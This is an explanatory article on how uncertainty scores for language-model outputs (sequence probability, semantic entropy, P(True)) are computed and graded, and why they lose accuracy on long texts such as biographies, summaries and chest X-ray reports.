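# Why uncertainty methods built for short answers lose accuracy on biographies, reports and summaries

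## How confidence is scored for a short answer, and what changes in a long one

Uncertainty quantification assigns each output of a language model a number that should be high when the output is likely to be wrong. A system can use that number to withhold an answer, pass the question to a person, or print a warning beside the text. The number is needed because language models write false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones.

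A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An uncertainty score can be based on those probabilities, on how much several answers to the same prompt disagree, or on the model's reply when asked whether its answer is right. These scores distinguish correct from incorrect output fairly well on trivia questions, but less well on biographies, reports and summaries.

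Most of these methods were also developed on trivia questions. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) compared 19 methods and noted that earlier studies had mostly tested them on isolated questions with short answers. One of their sample questions, which asks who wrote the novel *1984*, is enough to show how nearly all the scores work.

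### One answer and its token probabilities

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model answers "George Orwell" in two tokens. It gave "George" a probability of 0.6 and then, with "George" already written, gave "Orwell" 0.9. The sequence probability is the product, 0.54. For an answer of L tokens the formula is

p(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

where each factor is the probability of a token given the prompt and the tokens before it. A low product means high uncertainty.

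Suppose the same model phrases the same answer as "It was George Orwell", with token probabilities of 0.2, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.99. The product falls to 0.15, less than a third of the earlier score, although the content is the same. Part of the fall comes from the 0.2 on "It", and part comes from the added length, because every factor is below 1 and so every extra token lowers the product. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that longer responses get higher uncertainty under sequence probability for this reason.

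Length normalization is the usual remedy. It replaces the product by the average log-probability per token:

(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

The logs for "George Orwell" sum to −0.616 and average −0.308, while those for the longer phrasing sum to −1.894 and average −0.473. Converted back to probabilities, the averages are 0.73 and 0.62, so the gap is much narrower. Perplexity, a measure that speech recognition researchers were using in 1983, is the exponential of the negative average, here 1.36 and 1.61.

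Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, applied length-normalized scores to machine translation and speech recognition, where outputs routinely differ in length. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, interpreted dividing by length as assuming that an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They called this assumption approximately valid in some cases but found little theoretical justification for it.

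Mean token entropy also uses the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. The entropy of a distribution is −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. If "George" had probability 0.6 at the first step, and "It" and "Aldous" (as in Huxley) had 0.2 each, the entropy there is 0.95. If "Orwell" had 0.9 at the second step and "Eliot" had 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and the mean over the two steps is 0.64. Malinin and Gales noted that entropy relates to the chance of an error *at this position*, while the probability of the written token relates to the chance that *this token* is the error. In their experiments, measures based on the written token's probability detected errors better.

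### Several answers, grouped by meaning

The 0.2 on "It" reflects doubt about phrasing, not about the author, but all of the scores above count it as uncertainty.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to take the phrasing out. The procedure starts by drawing several sampled responses, that is, several answers from the same model to the same prompt. It then puts responses that mean the same thing into one group, and computes the entropy over the groups:

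SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c, found by adding up the sequence probabilities of the responses in it.

Suppose ten draws on the Orwell question produce "George Orwell" five times, "It was George Orwell" three times and "Aldous Huxley" twice. Counting each wording separately gives shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.03. Merging the two Orwell wordings gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2, with an entropy of 0.50. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the answer is Orwell or Huxley, which is what the score should measure.

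This calculation estimated each group's probability from the number of responses in it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed this discrete variant for models whose owners do not release token probabilities. They found that it performs about as well as the full version.

To group the responses, Kuhn and colleagues used an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Two responses go into the same group only if each follows from the other. The classifier receives each response together with the question, because an answer such as "George Orwell" makes no claim on its own. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time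 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage.

The method works on such questions because a model's sampled answers differ more in meaning when the model is wrong. In their tests, the largest model's ten sampled responses to a TriviaQA question had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when its answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

Grouping can go wrong even here. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when a television service was launched. Some samples gave a full date and others only the year, so the procedure put them in different groups and returned a high entropy for a correct answer. Sampling also cannot reveal errors that stay the same across samples. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the entropy is zero and the answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claims to errors that change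 arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

Similarity-graph scores, such as Degree Matrix, Eccentricity and SumEigV, replace the yes-or-no grouping with a graded similarity between every pair of samples. Each sample is a point in a network, and more similar samples have stronger links. Uncertainty is high when the links are weak or the network splits into several loosely connected clusters.

### The model's own estimate

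Confidence can also be scored by asking the model whether its answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model the original question and its own proposed answer, then asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The score, called P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". If the proposed answer is "George Orwell" and the model assigns 0.8 to "(A)", P(True) for that answer is 0.8.

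Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical answers. Adding examples improved the calibration. Listing five sampled responses in the prompt, as "brainstormed ideas", before asking about one of them improved the judgments further on all the short-answer tasks. Listing samples helped less when the answer was a program or a written-out math solution, an early hint that length matters even when the model judges the answers.

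Verbalized confidence does not use token probabilities. The prompt asks the model for a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the model writes one, such as 0.9. Bakman and colleagues credit this method to 2023 work by Tian and others, and *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) still includes a version of it among the methods it compares.

### How researchers grade a score

An uncertainty score is only as good as its record at separating good outputs from bad ones. Three measures of that record recur in the literature, and four outputs are enough to show how they differ. (Confidence is uncertainty turned around, so that high is good.)

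| Output | Confidence | Correct? | Quality from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 | no | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | yes | 0.8 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0.3 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. (Kuhn and colleagues printed this definition with the direction reversed; Farquhar and colleagues state it correctly.) The table holds two correct outputs, A and C, and two incorrect ones, B and D, which makes four pairs. A has higher confidence than both B and D, while C has higher confidence than D but lower than B. The correct output therefore ranks higher in three of the four pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues averaged AUROC over 30 combinations of model and task with answers about a sentence long, and got 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698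 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping.

The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, measures how much quality improves when the most uncertain outputs go first. The average quality of the four outputs is 0.6. Discard D, the least confident, and the average of the rest is 0.7. Discard C as well and it drops to 0.65, because C was a good output with a middling score. A perfect ranking would have thrown out D and then B, for averages of 0.7 and 0.9. Random discarding leaves the average at 0.6, in expectation. The formula that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) gives is

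PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) ÷ (area for perfect order − area for random order)

with each area lying under a curve of average quality against the share of outputs discarded. Adding up the gains over 0.6 at the two steps stands in for the area here. The score gained 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, the perfect order 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the PRR is 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or about 0.38.

The example stops at two rejections out of four because many studies compute PRR only over the first half of the curve. *ReDAct* (2026) does so because heavy rejection artificially inflates the quality of the remaining outputs, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) does so because discarding more than half of all outputs is rarely practical. In older work, Malinin and Gales, who trace the measure to a 2017 paper, replaced the rejected outputs with reference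 texts instead of dropping them. PRR values from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

Calibration error measures how far confidence values are from observed accuracy. Outputs with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct 80% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions by confidence, divide them into ten bins of equal size, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. For four outputs, two bins are enough. A and B have an average confidence of 0.8 and one of them is correct, so the gap is 0.3. C and D have an average confidence of 0.4 and one of them is correct, so the gap is 0.1. The calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.2. Dividing all four confidences by ten raises the calibration error to 0.44 but leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order of the outputs has not changed.

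Only scores on a probability scale, such as P(True) and verbalized confidence, can have a calibration error. An entropy of 0.50 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of correct answers. Sequence probability doesn't qualify either, even though it is a probability. Kuhn and colleagues explain that it is the model's probability for one string of tokens, while the probability of a meaning is the sum over every possible way of expressing it.

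AUROC and calibration error in this form both require a yes-or-no correctness label for each output. PRR can use graded quality scores, which makes it the natural choice for translation and summarization, where few outputs are simply right or wrong. To compute AUROC from graded scores, researchers have to pick a cut-off. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, counted an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, exceeded 0.3.

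But grades can make an uncertainty score look less accurate than it is. Malinin and Gales got PRR values of 65.9% on clean English speech and 45.8% on English-to-German translation with the same type of score. They attribute the difference to the quality measure, because a good translation may share few words with the reference and get a low grade, which makes a correctly low uncertainty score look like a mistake.

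### What a short answer lets a score take for granted

The formulas can be applied to any text. But inferring from a high uncertainty score that an answer is probably wrong depends on properties that a short answer like "George Orwell" has and a longer text may lack.

1. The answer makes one claim, a claim being a short statement that carries one piece of information and that someone can judge true or false by itself.
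2. The answer is right or wrong as a whole. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly for this reason, since establishing the truth is easier there than for summaries, and Santilli and colleagues made the same choice on the same grounds.
3. Answers hardly vary in length. On TriviaQA, where the reference answers are single words or very short phrases, Kuhn and colleagues found that length normalization made no difference. On CoQA, which mixes shorter and longer answers, it made a large one.
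4. Any two sampled responses either agree or they don't.
5. The content sits in a few tokens, and the answer contains little else.

These properties hold to varying degrees. The sentence-length answers that Farquhar and colleagues collected averaged 96 characters with a standard deviation of 70, so the third property is already doubtful for full sentences. The fifth was never fully reliable either. Kuhn and colleagues conceded that semantic entropy still gives too much weight to tokens that carry no content, and MARS, one of the methods Bakman and colleagues tested, weights each token by its importance to the answer. For a two-word answer, all the properties hold closely enough that a single number can represent confidence in the whole answer.

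### The same properties in a four-sentence biography

Change the prompt from "who wrote *1984*?" to "write a short biography of George Orwell", and a model might produce this:

> George Orwell was an English novelist, born Eric Arthur Blair in 1903. He went to school at Eton and then studied at Oxford. He served as a policeman in Burma and later fought in the Spanish Civil War. He died in London in 1950, the year after his novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* came out.

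It makes about eleven claims: four in the first sentence, two each in the second and third, and three in the last. A response-level score is a single uncertainty value for the whole output, so it covers all of these claims at once. The alternative, a claim-level score, gives each claim its own value but requires splitting the text into claims first.

Ten of the eleven claims are true. "Studied at Oxford" is false because Orwell never went to university. The biography's factual precision, the share of its claims that a reference source supports, is 10 out of 11, or 0.91. The biography as a whole has no obvious yes-or-no label. Requiring every claim to be true would give it the same label as a biography with eleven invented claims. Labelling each claim separately avoids this problem, but researchers must then choose whether to compare claims across all biographies (pooled ranking) or only within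 the same biography (within-response ranking). Short answers don't require this choice, and the two methods can give different results for the same confidence score.

The text runs to roughly 65 tokens, but another biography from the same model might be two sentences or a full page. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the sequence probability would be about 0.04 at this length and about 0.00005 at three times the length, even though the per-token probability is the same. Length normalization would return 0.95 for both. This removes the difference caused by length, but it creates other problems on real biographies.

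Agreement between samples is also harder to measure in a long answer. A second draw from the model might say that Orwell was shot through the throat in Spain in 1937 and worked for the BBC during the Second World War. Both statements are true, but neither appears in the first biography. The two texts don't contradict each other, but neither follows from the other. A test that requires entailment in both directions will therefore put them in separate groups, just as it separated Orwell from Huxley. Farquhar and colleagues anticipated this problem, describing semantic entropy as most natural for sentences that express a single proposition and trickier for passages in which many propositions might agree only in part.

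The error is one word, "Oxford", among some sixty tokens of grammar, names and correct facts. Suppose the model gave that word a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.95. The biography's length-normalized probability is then 0.93, compared with 0.95 if "Oxford" had been as probable as the rest. In a two-token answer, the same drop in one token would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.53.

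## The same scores on short answers, summaries and medical reports

The Orwell biography example used invented token probabilities. It shows how averaging can hide one wrong word, but not how much accuracy real scores lose on real text. Measuring that requires running the same scores on the same models over several kinds of output.

### Trivia, translation and news summaries

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* compares 28 uncertainty scores across tasks, using two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. Base models are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The tasks included trivia questions from TriviaQA, school maths problems from GSM8k, German-to-English translation, and one-sentence summaries of BBC articles from XSum.

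The table gives the PRR of five scores on Mistral 7B. The quality grade for the maths problems was accuracy, and a model called COMET graded the translations. The other quality grades came from AlignScore, a model that judges whether an output and a reference text agree in content.

| | Trivia (AlignScore) | Maths (accuracy) | Translation (COMET) | Translation (AlignScore) | Summaries (AlignScore) |
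|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reference length, tokens | 4 | 129 | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| Sequence probability | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.15 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.15 | −0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Degree Matrix | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

With AlignScore as the quality measure for every task, the PRR of sequence probability falls from 0.63 on trivia to 0.12 on translation and 0.06 on summaries. Perplexity and mean token entropy have negative PRRs on summaries, which means that discarding the outputs they rate most uncertain leaves a worse set than discarding at random. Stable LM also has negative PRRs on summaries, with −0.09 for sequence probability and −0.41 for mean token entropy. Semantic entropy and Degree Matrix, which compare sampled responses, keep about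 half of their trivia PRR on summaries, scoring between 0.28 and 0.30 on both models.

P(True) already scored poorly on trivia, so it had little accuracy to lose on longer texts. Its PRR on trivia was −0.12 with Mistral and 0.13 with Stable LM, and the researchers suspect that both models were too small to judge their own answers.

### What length does not explain

Length alone can't explain the summaries' scores in the table. The summaries are slightly shorter than the translations, yet sequence probability ranks the translations fairly well when they are graded with COMET. It still scores 0.47 on the maths solutions, which are four times as long as either. A maths solution ends in one number that is right or wrong, so it shares one property with short answers however long the working is.

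The size of the drop also depends on which short task the summaries are compared with. Answers to CoQA's conversational questions about a supplied passage are as short as trivia answers, but Degree Matrix scored only 0.35 on them with Mistral. Its score on summaries is less than half its score on trivia but only slightly below its score on CoQA. Sequence probability loses most of its value in both comparisons, falling from 0.33 on CoQA to 0.06 on summaries.

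On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's summaries had an average AlignScore of 0.07 and Stable LM's 0.03, compared with 0.74 and 0.69 for their trivia answers. The models got no worked examples for the summarization task. By this measure nearly all their summaries were bad, so an uncertainty score had few good ones to separate from the rest, and the ranking among the bad ones depended on small, arbitrary differences in grading. The uncertainty scores' apparent weakness on summaries may partly be a weakness of these two models at summarizing, or of AlignScore at recognizing a decent summary.

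The researchers also pooled the outputs of all tasks and both models and divided them by length into seven groups of roughly equal size. Sequence probability had a PRR of 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 for outputs above 210 characters. Degree Matrix had a PRR of 0.64 in the shortest group, 0.78 for outputs of 139 to 210 characters, and 0.63 in the longest group. At face value, comparing samples works as well on long outputs as on short ones.

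That reading is hard to reconcile with the results on separate tasks. Degree Matrix never exceeded 0.41 on translation, summarization or maths, under any grade, with either model. Pooling the tasks probably explains the difference. Translations have an average AlignScore above 0.8 and summaries an average below 0.1, so a score gets a high PRR in a mixed group merely by being higher for summaries than for translations. That is no help to a system that uses the score, because its task is already known. The falling figures for sequence probability come from the same mixed groups, so they don't cleanly measure the effect of length either.

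### From multiple choice to several sentences

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared uncertainty methods on short, sentence-length and long answers. They tested twelve openly available models that answer questions about images, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The short-answer tests were two multiple-choice sets and MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions that call for a few words. The sentence-length test had 200 questions that require a complete grammatical sentence. The long-answer tests were LLaVA-Bench, which has 60 open-ended instructions, and the MM-Vet questions again, this time with an instruction to give a complete response. A language model judged every answer correct or incorrect.

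| AUROC, average over twelve models | Short | Sentence | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Kernel language entropy uses the same samples as semantic entropy but scores how similar each pair is in meaning instead of sorting the samples into groups. It performed best on short and long answers, while P(True) performed best on sentences. The two token entropies were competitive on short answers but close to chance on long ones.

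The token entropies in the table come from a second generation at a temperature of 1 (temperature sets how freely a model departs from its most probable token). Each model first wrote its answer at a temperature of 0.1, which puts nearly all the probability on one token whether or not the model is right. At that setting, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.62 on short answers and 0.56 on long ones. The second generation raised these to 0.75 and 0.57, so a poor choice of temperature can't explain the weakness on long text.

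Seifi and colleagues attribute the weakness to the weak link between any single token's entropy and whether a long answer is right. In a multiple-choice reply, the letter is the answer, so uncertainty about the letter is uncertainty about the answer. When the content is spread over a whole sentence, the most uncertain token may be an adjective or the start of a clause, where several continuations would have been equally true. Averaging entropy across tokens doesn't help, because the few tokens that carry the facts then count no more than the rest. The table's rows for maximum and mean entropy fall almost together, which fits this explanation.

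They suggest that P(True) does well on sentences because each has one fact to be unsure about, while a single verdict on a long answer has to cover many. The figures support this only in part. P(True) has the same AUROC on long answers as on sentences, 0.72, and loses its lead because the sampling methods improve. Abstention, in which the prompt tells the model to write "UNKNOWN" when it is unsure, does get much worse. Used as a score, it falls from 0.67 on sentences to 0.54 on long answers.

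Model size also matters. Over all test sets, the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from models with at least 26 billion parameters, P(True) reached 0.76 and kernel language entropy 0.72. This makes the LM-Polygraph researchers' suspicion about small models more plausible, and their near-zero results for P(True) shouldn't be assumed to hold for larger ones.

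AUROC understates how serious the loss would be in use. Suppose a system declines some questions so that at most 20% of the answers it gives are wrong. If it used the highest token entropy to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 49% of the questions that need short answers, 47% of those that need a sentence and 9% of those that need long answers. Question difficulty explains little of the drop for long answers. The models were right on 62% of the short-answer questions and 56% of the long-answer ones, so a perfect ranking would let the system answer 78% and 70% of them. P(True) was the best score for long answers, but with it the system could answer only 36% of the questions, about half of what a perfect ranking would allow.

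Two of the three sets in the short group are multiple choice, so the short and long groups differ in more than length. MM-Vet allows a partial check because the model answered the same questions both briefly and at length. Ten sampled answers fell into an average of 5.6 groups by meaning when they were brief and 5.5 when they were long, compared with 1.4 and 2.3 on the two multiple-choice sets. The uniformity that makes semantic entropy less effective on multiple choice therefore comes from the list of options and has little to do with brevity.

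Abstention did change on those same 218 questions. Models wrote "UNKNOWN" in 16.8% of brief answers and 3.3% of full ones, about a fifth as often. The questions were identical, so the drop came from asking for a complete response and not from a difference in difficulty.

Seifi and colleagues used their results to write a rule that chooses the score by answer length. It uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones. The rule came within 0.01 AUROC of the best single score in each group. It needs two model passes per question, compared with eleven for kernel language entropy. Flagging every answer on which the model abstains took one more pass and raised the AUROC to 0.81 on short answers and 0.79 on sentences, but only to 0.74 on long answers.

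Those long-answer figures also have a labelling problem, which the authors acknowledge. The judge gave each response a single verdict, so a long description with one wrong detail could get the same label as one with nothing right in it. The label also doesn't distinguish invented details from omissions.

### Grading a summary

Grading quality on a scale doesn't fully solve this, because a summary can be accurate but leave out the main point, or read well but misstate the article. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collects 31 automatic quality metrics and sorts most of them by whether they measure relevance (the summary contains only the important information), consistency (its facts agree with the source text), coherence (its sentences form a whole) or fluency (each sentence is well written). The remaining metrics give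 an overall rating.

They then computed the PRR of 14 uncertainty scores on three models' summaries of emails and news articles, using each metric in turn to grade the summaries. For Llama 2's email summaries, their main results compare six scores, and five of the six rank first under at least one metric. Sequence probability has a PRR of 0.21 when the grades come from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, but −0.13 when they come from SummaC, which checks for hallucinated content.

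Even if researchers choose the dimension in advance, the ranking of the scores can depend on the grader. SummaC and the consistency version of UniEval are both meant to measure factual agreement, but P(True) is the best of the six scores under SummaC, at 0.10, and the worst under UniEval, at −0.38. Results can also reverse with a single grader, depending on the text it is given alongside the summary. When He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the consistency of the same summaries, first with the reference summary and then with the original email, sequence probability got −0.25 with the first set of ratings and 0.10 with the second.

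The LM-Polygraph results contain a similar reversal. One of the 28 scores, Conditional PMI, accounts for how probable the summary's words would have been without the article. On Stable LM's news summaries, its PRR was 0.61 with ROUGE-L, far above that of every other score, but 0.04 with AlignScore. The researchers thought ROUGE-L might be the cause.

So the ranking of uncertainty scores on summaries depends on the metric, and a score that ranks first under one metric can rank last under another. The low values are a more robust finding, since no combination of the six scores and 31 metrics for the email summaries exceeded a PRR of 0.27. This figure isn't directly comparable with the roughly 0.6 on trivia, because He and colleagues followed the rejection curve to its end while LM-Polygraph stopped halfway. If bad metrics were the only problem, at least a few of the 186 pairings would probably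 have had high PRRs.

The uncertainty scores also performed poorly against human judgment, seldom reaching a positive PRR on 100 dialogue summaries that people had annotated along seven dimensions. That is a small sample, and He and colleagues ran each experiment once. They also waver in their conclusions, writing in one place that automatic metrics can still identify the best uncertainty score, and in another that the metrics' ranking of the scores is inconsistent with the ranking based on human annotations.

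### Chest X-ray reports

Errors are more serious in radiology reports, which are also a different kind of text. A report on a chest X-ray is short, follows a fixed pattern and consists largely of statements that something is normal or absent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, studied reports by RaDialog, a model that writes them from the image, on the hospital dataset MIMIC-CXR. They did not include a short-answer task, so their results show how well the scores work on reports but not how much accuracy is lost compared with short answers.

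They did not use semantic entropy. They argue that long texts tend to look alike as wholes, so comparing entire reports is not very informative, and that no entailment model existed for the fine distinctions of radiology. X-ray reports share most of their sentences, so samples that disagree about the diagnosis can still closely resemble each other. The Orwell example had the opposite problem, because two true biographies fell into separate groups when they mentioned different facts.

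Their own score compares clinical content. For each X-ray the model writes one report and ten further samples. GREEN, a metric that matches the findings of two reports and counts the errors, then measures how well the report agrees with each sample:

uncertainty = average over the samples of (1 − GREEN(report, sample))

If the ten GREEN values average 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.3. To see whether high uncertainty went with poor reports, Wang and colleagues graded each report against the radiologist's own and computed the correlation between uncertainty and grade, where −1 would be perfect. With GREEN as the grade, the correlation was −0.53 for their score, −0.39 for lexical similarity (which compares the wording of the samples), −0.36 for length-normalized entropy and −0.33 for plain entropy over the samples.

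The comparison somewhat favours their method, because GREEN is used in both the uncertainty score and the grade. The lead shrinks under other grades. With RadCliQ, a different measure of clinical accuracy, the correlations are −0.41 for their score and −0.37 for lexical similarity. With BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, lexical similarity is marginally ahead. Their score's advantage over the two entropies is clearer and holds under every grade. This agrees with the text results above, where scores built on token probabilities also lose the most accuracy.

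When Wang and colleagues discarded the 20% of reports with the highest uncertainty, the average GREEN grade of the rest rose by 10% in relative terms for one model and 9.2% for another. Discarding uncertain reports also reduced the frequency of references to earlier examinations that never took place, a common hallucination in this field, while discarding reports at random left it unchanged. These gains are useful, but to get them a hospital would have to send one report in five back to a radiologist.

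The average correlation between uncertainty and GREEN does not hold for reports on patients with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), where the correlation was −0.08, close to zero. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the condition's rarity in the training data, where it accounted for only about 1% of positive cases.

Stock sentences could produce a similar failure by themselves. In an invented report of seven sentences, six are routine ("The heart size is normal"), and all ten samples repeat them. The seventh reports a small pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and only five samples agree. If the report's score is the average disagreement over its sentences, it gets 0.5 ÷ 7, or 0.07. A second report, in which nine of the ten samples support each sentence, gets 0.10. A system that rejects the more uncertain report would reject the second and keep the first, even though the samples were evenly split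 on the pneumothorax.

It is still unclear whether this happens in practice. The main experiments by Wang and colleagues don't separate routine sentences from abnormal findings, or compare reports that have many stock sentences with reports that have few. Such masking could explain the pneumothorax result, but the model may instead have seen too few cases for its uncertainty to rise where it makes mistakes. Telling the two apart would require comparing the uncertainty of the pneumothorax sentence alone with that of the full report.

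The same researchers also built a score for single sentences. A program called RadGraph extracts the body parts and observations from a sentence and labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The sentence's uncertainty is the share of these items that a sample lacks, averaged over the ten samples. In the invented report, the pneumothorax sentence would get about 0.5 and the routine sentences 0, so the routine sentences could no longer obscure the disagreement.

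In RaDialog's reports, the sentence with the highest uncertainty was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time, but the sentence with the lowest uncertainty was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to confident hallucinations, which are false statements that the model repeats from sample to sample. Finer scoring doesn't remove these, just as some of the drop remains when researchers score biographies claim by claim.

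However, scoring by sentence misses important findings that the report leaves out. If the original report never mentions the pneumothorax but several samples do, the report-level score can reflect the disagreement, because GREEN compares the findings of both texts. The sentence-level score measures only whether the findings in the report are accurate, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation.

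## Biographies that mix true and false claims

Biographies are easier to check claim by claim than X-ray reports, because they mostly contain names, dates and events that someone can look up. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by three chatbots into single claims and had people check each one. Much of the later research on long answers reuses their prompts or method.

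### How FActScore labels a biography

The researchers chose 183 people from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, all of whom had a Wikipedia page. They sorted the candidates into 20 categories (five levels of fame in each of four world regions) and sampled evenly across them, so that famous people would not dominate the sample. They measured fame by how often Wikipedia mentions the person or how often readers view the person's page, whichever is larger. The levels range from "very rare" (a count below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more).

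InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI each received the prompt "Tell me a bio of" and a name. Only PerplexityAI could search the web. InstructGPT then drafted a list of the claims in each answer, and annotators corrected the draft, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Two people checked a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the chatbot. The work cost about $4 per answer.

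| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Claims per answer | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Factual precision | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

Factual precision in the table excludes refusals and counts irrelevant claims as unsupported. Counting irrelevant claims this way lowers PerplexityAI's score the most, because it often copied search results unrelated to the person. Without those claims, its factual precision would be about 85%.

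Sentences in ChatGPT biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. The sentence "He went to school at Eton and then studied at Oxford", from the invented Orwell biography, also mixes the two. Even scoring each sentence separately, as Wang and colleagues did for X-ray reports, would often give a true claim and a false one the same score.

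Some claims are relevant only if an earlier one is true. One answer said that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in a particular television programme. The annotators listed her appearance and the fact that it was a television programme as separate claims. Wikipedia does not support the appearance, so the checkers marked the description of the programme as irrelevant, although it was correct.

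Checking claims separately can also be too lenient, because a biography can be false even if every claim in it is supported. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, gave models Wikipedia passages about people who share a name. Llama 2 13B wrote one biography of a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year is a swimmer's, and the year of death is that of an American football figure. FActScore gives this text 100% because it checks each claim against all of Wikipedia.

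Chiang and Lee then required all claims that seem to be about one person to match a single Wikipedia page. Under this stricter rule, the scores of two open models fell by 8% to 16%. Chiang and Lee chose ambiguous names on purpose, so the problem should be less common in ordinary use.

### Fame and factual precision

ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. The other two chatbots showed the same pattern, and all three were also less accurate later in a biography. Earlier studies had found that models answer short questions less accurately when the subject is rare, but that giving them documents to read mostly closes the gap. In biographies, the gap remained even for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Its factual precision halved as the people became more obscure.

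Some of this fall may come from how the claims were checked. Wikipedia has less material on obscure people, so checkers will more often find no support there for a true claim. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rare and very rare people, and found that three were true. Thirty claims is a small sample, but if one in ten unsupported claims about the rarest people were true, ChatGPT's precision for them would rise from 16% to about 24%, still far below 80%.

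*LLMPEDIA* (2026), a much larger audit, reports verdicts on 20,092 claims from an encyclopedia that language models wrote from memory. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of true claims fell from 94% to 56%, but the share of false ones stayed below 2%. The share that the available evidence could neither confirm nor refute grew instead. The paper concludes that the model doesn't assert more falsehoods about obscure subjects.

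Their figures can't establish that, because a claim without evidence may still be an invention. Min and colleagues searched the web and found support for only one such claim in ten, although they used an older model. But FActScore's "not supported" label covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims it doesn't mention, so the fall to 16% isn't due only to proven errors. If more true claims are marked "not supported" when the person is obscure, any uncertainty score that is lower for obscure people will look more accurate than it is.

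### Stronger models

The three chatbots from 2023 are out of date, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for newer models on FActScore's biography prompts. Another model, o3, graded each answer. It listed the relevant claims, checked them in batches of ten by searching the web, and marked each one true, false or unsure.

OpenAI reports that, without web access, the reasoning version of GPT-5 made errors in 3.7% of its claims, compared with 24.2% for o3 and 5.6% for the older GPT-4o. With web access, the rate was 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3. Newer models aren't always more accurate from memory, but the best of these figures are far better than anything in the 2023 table.

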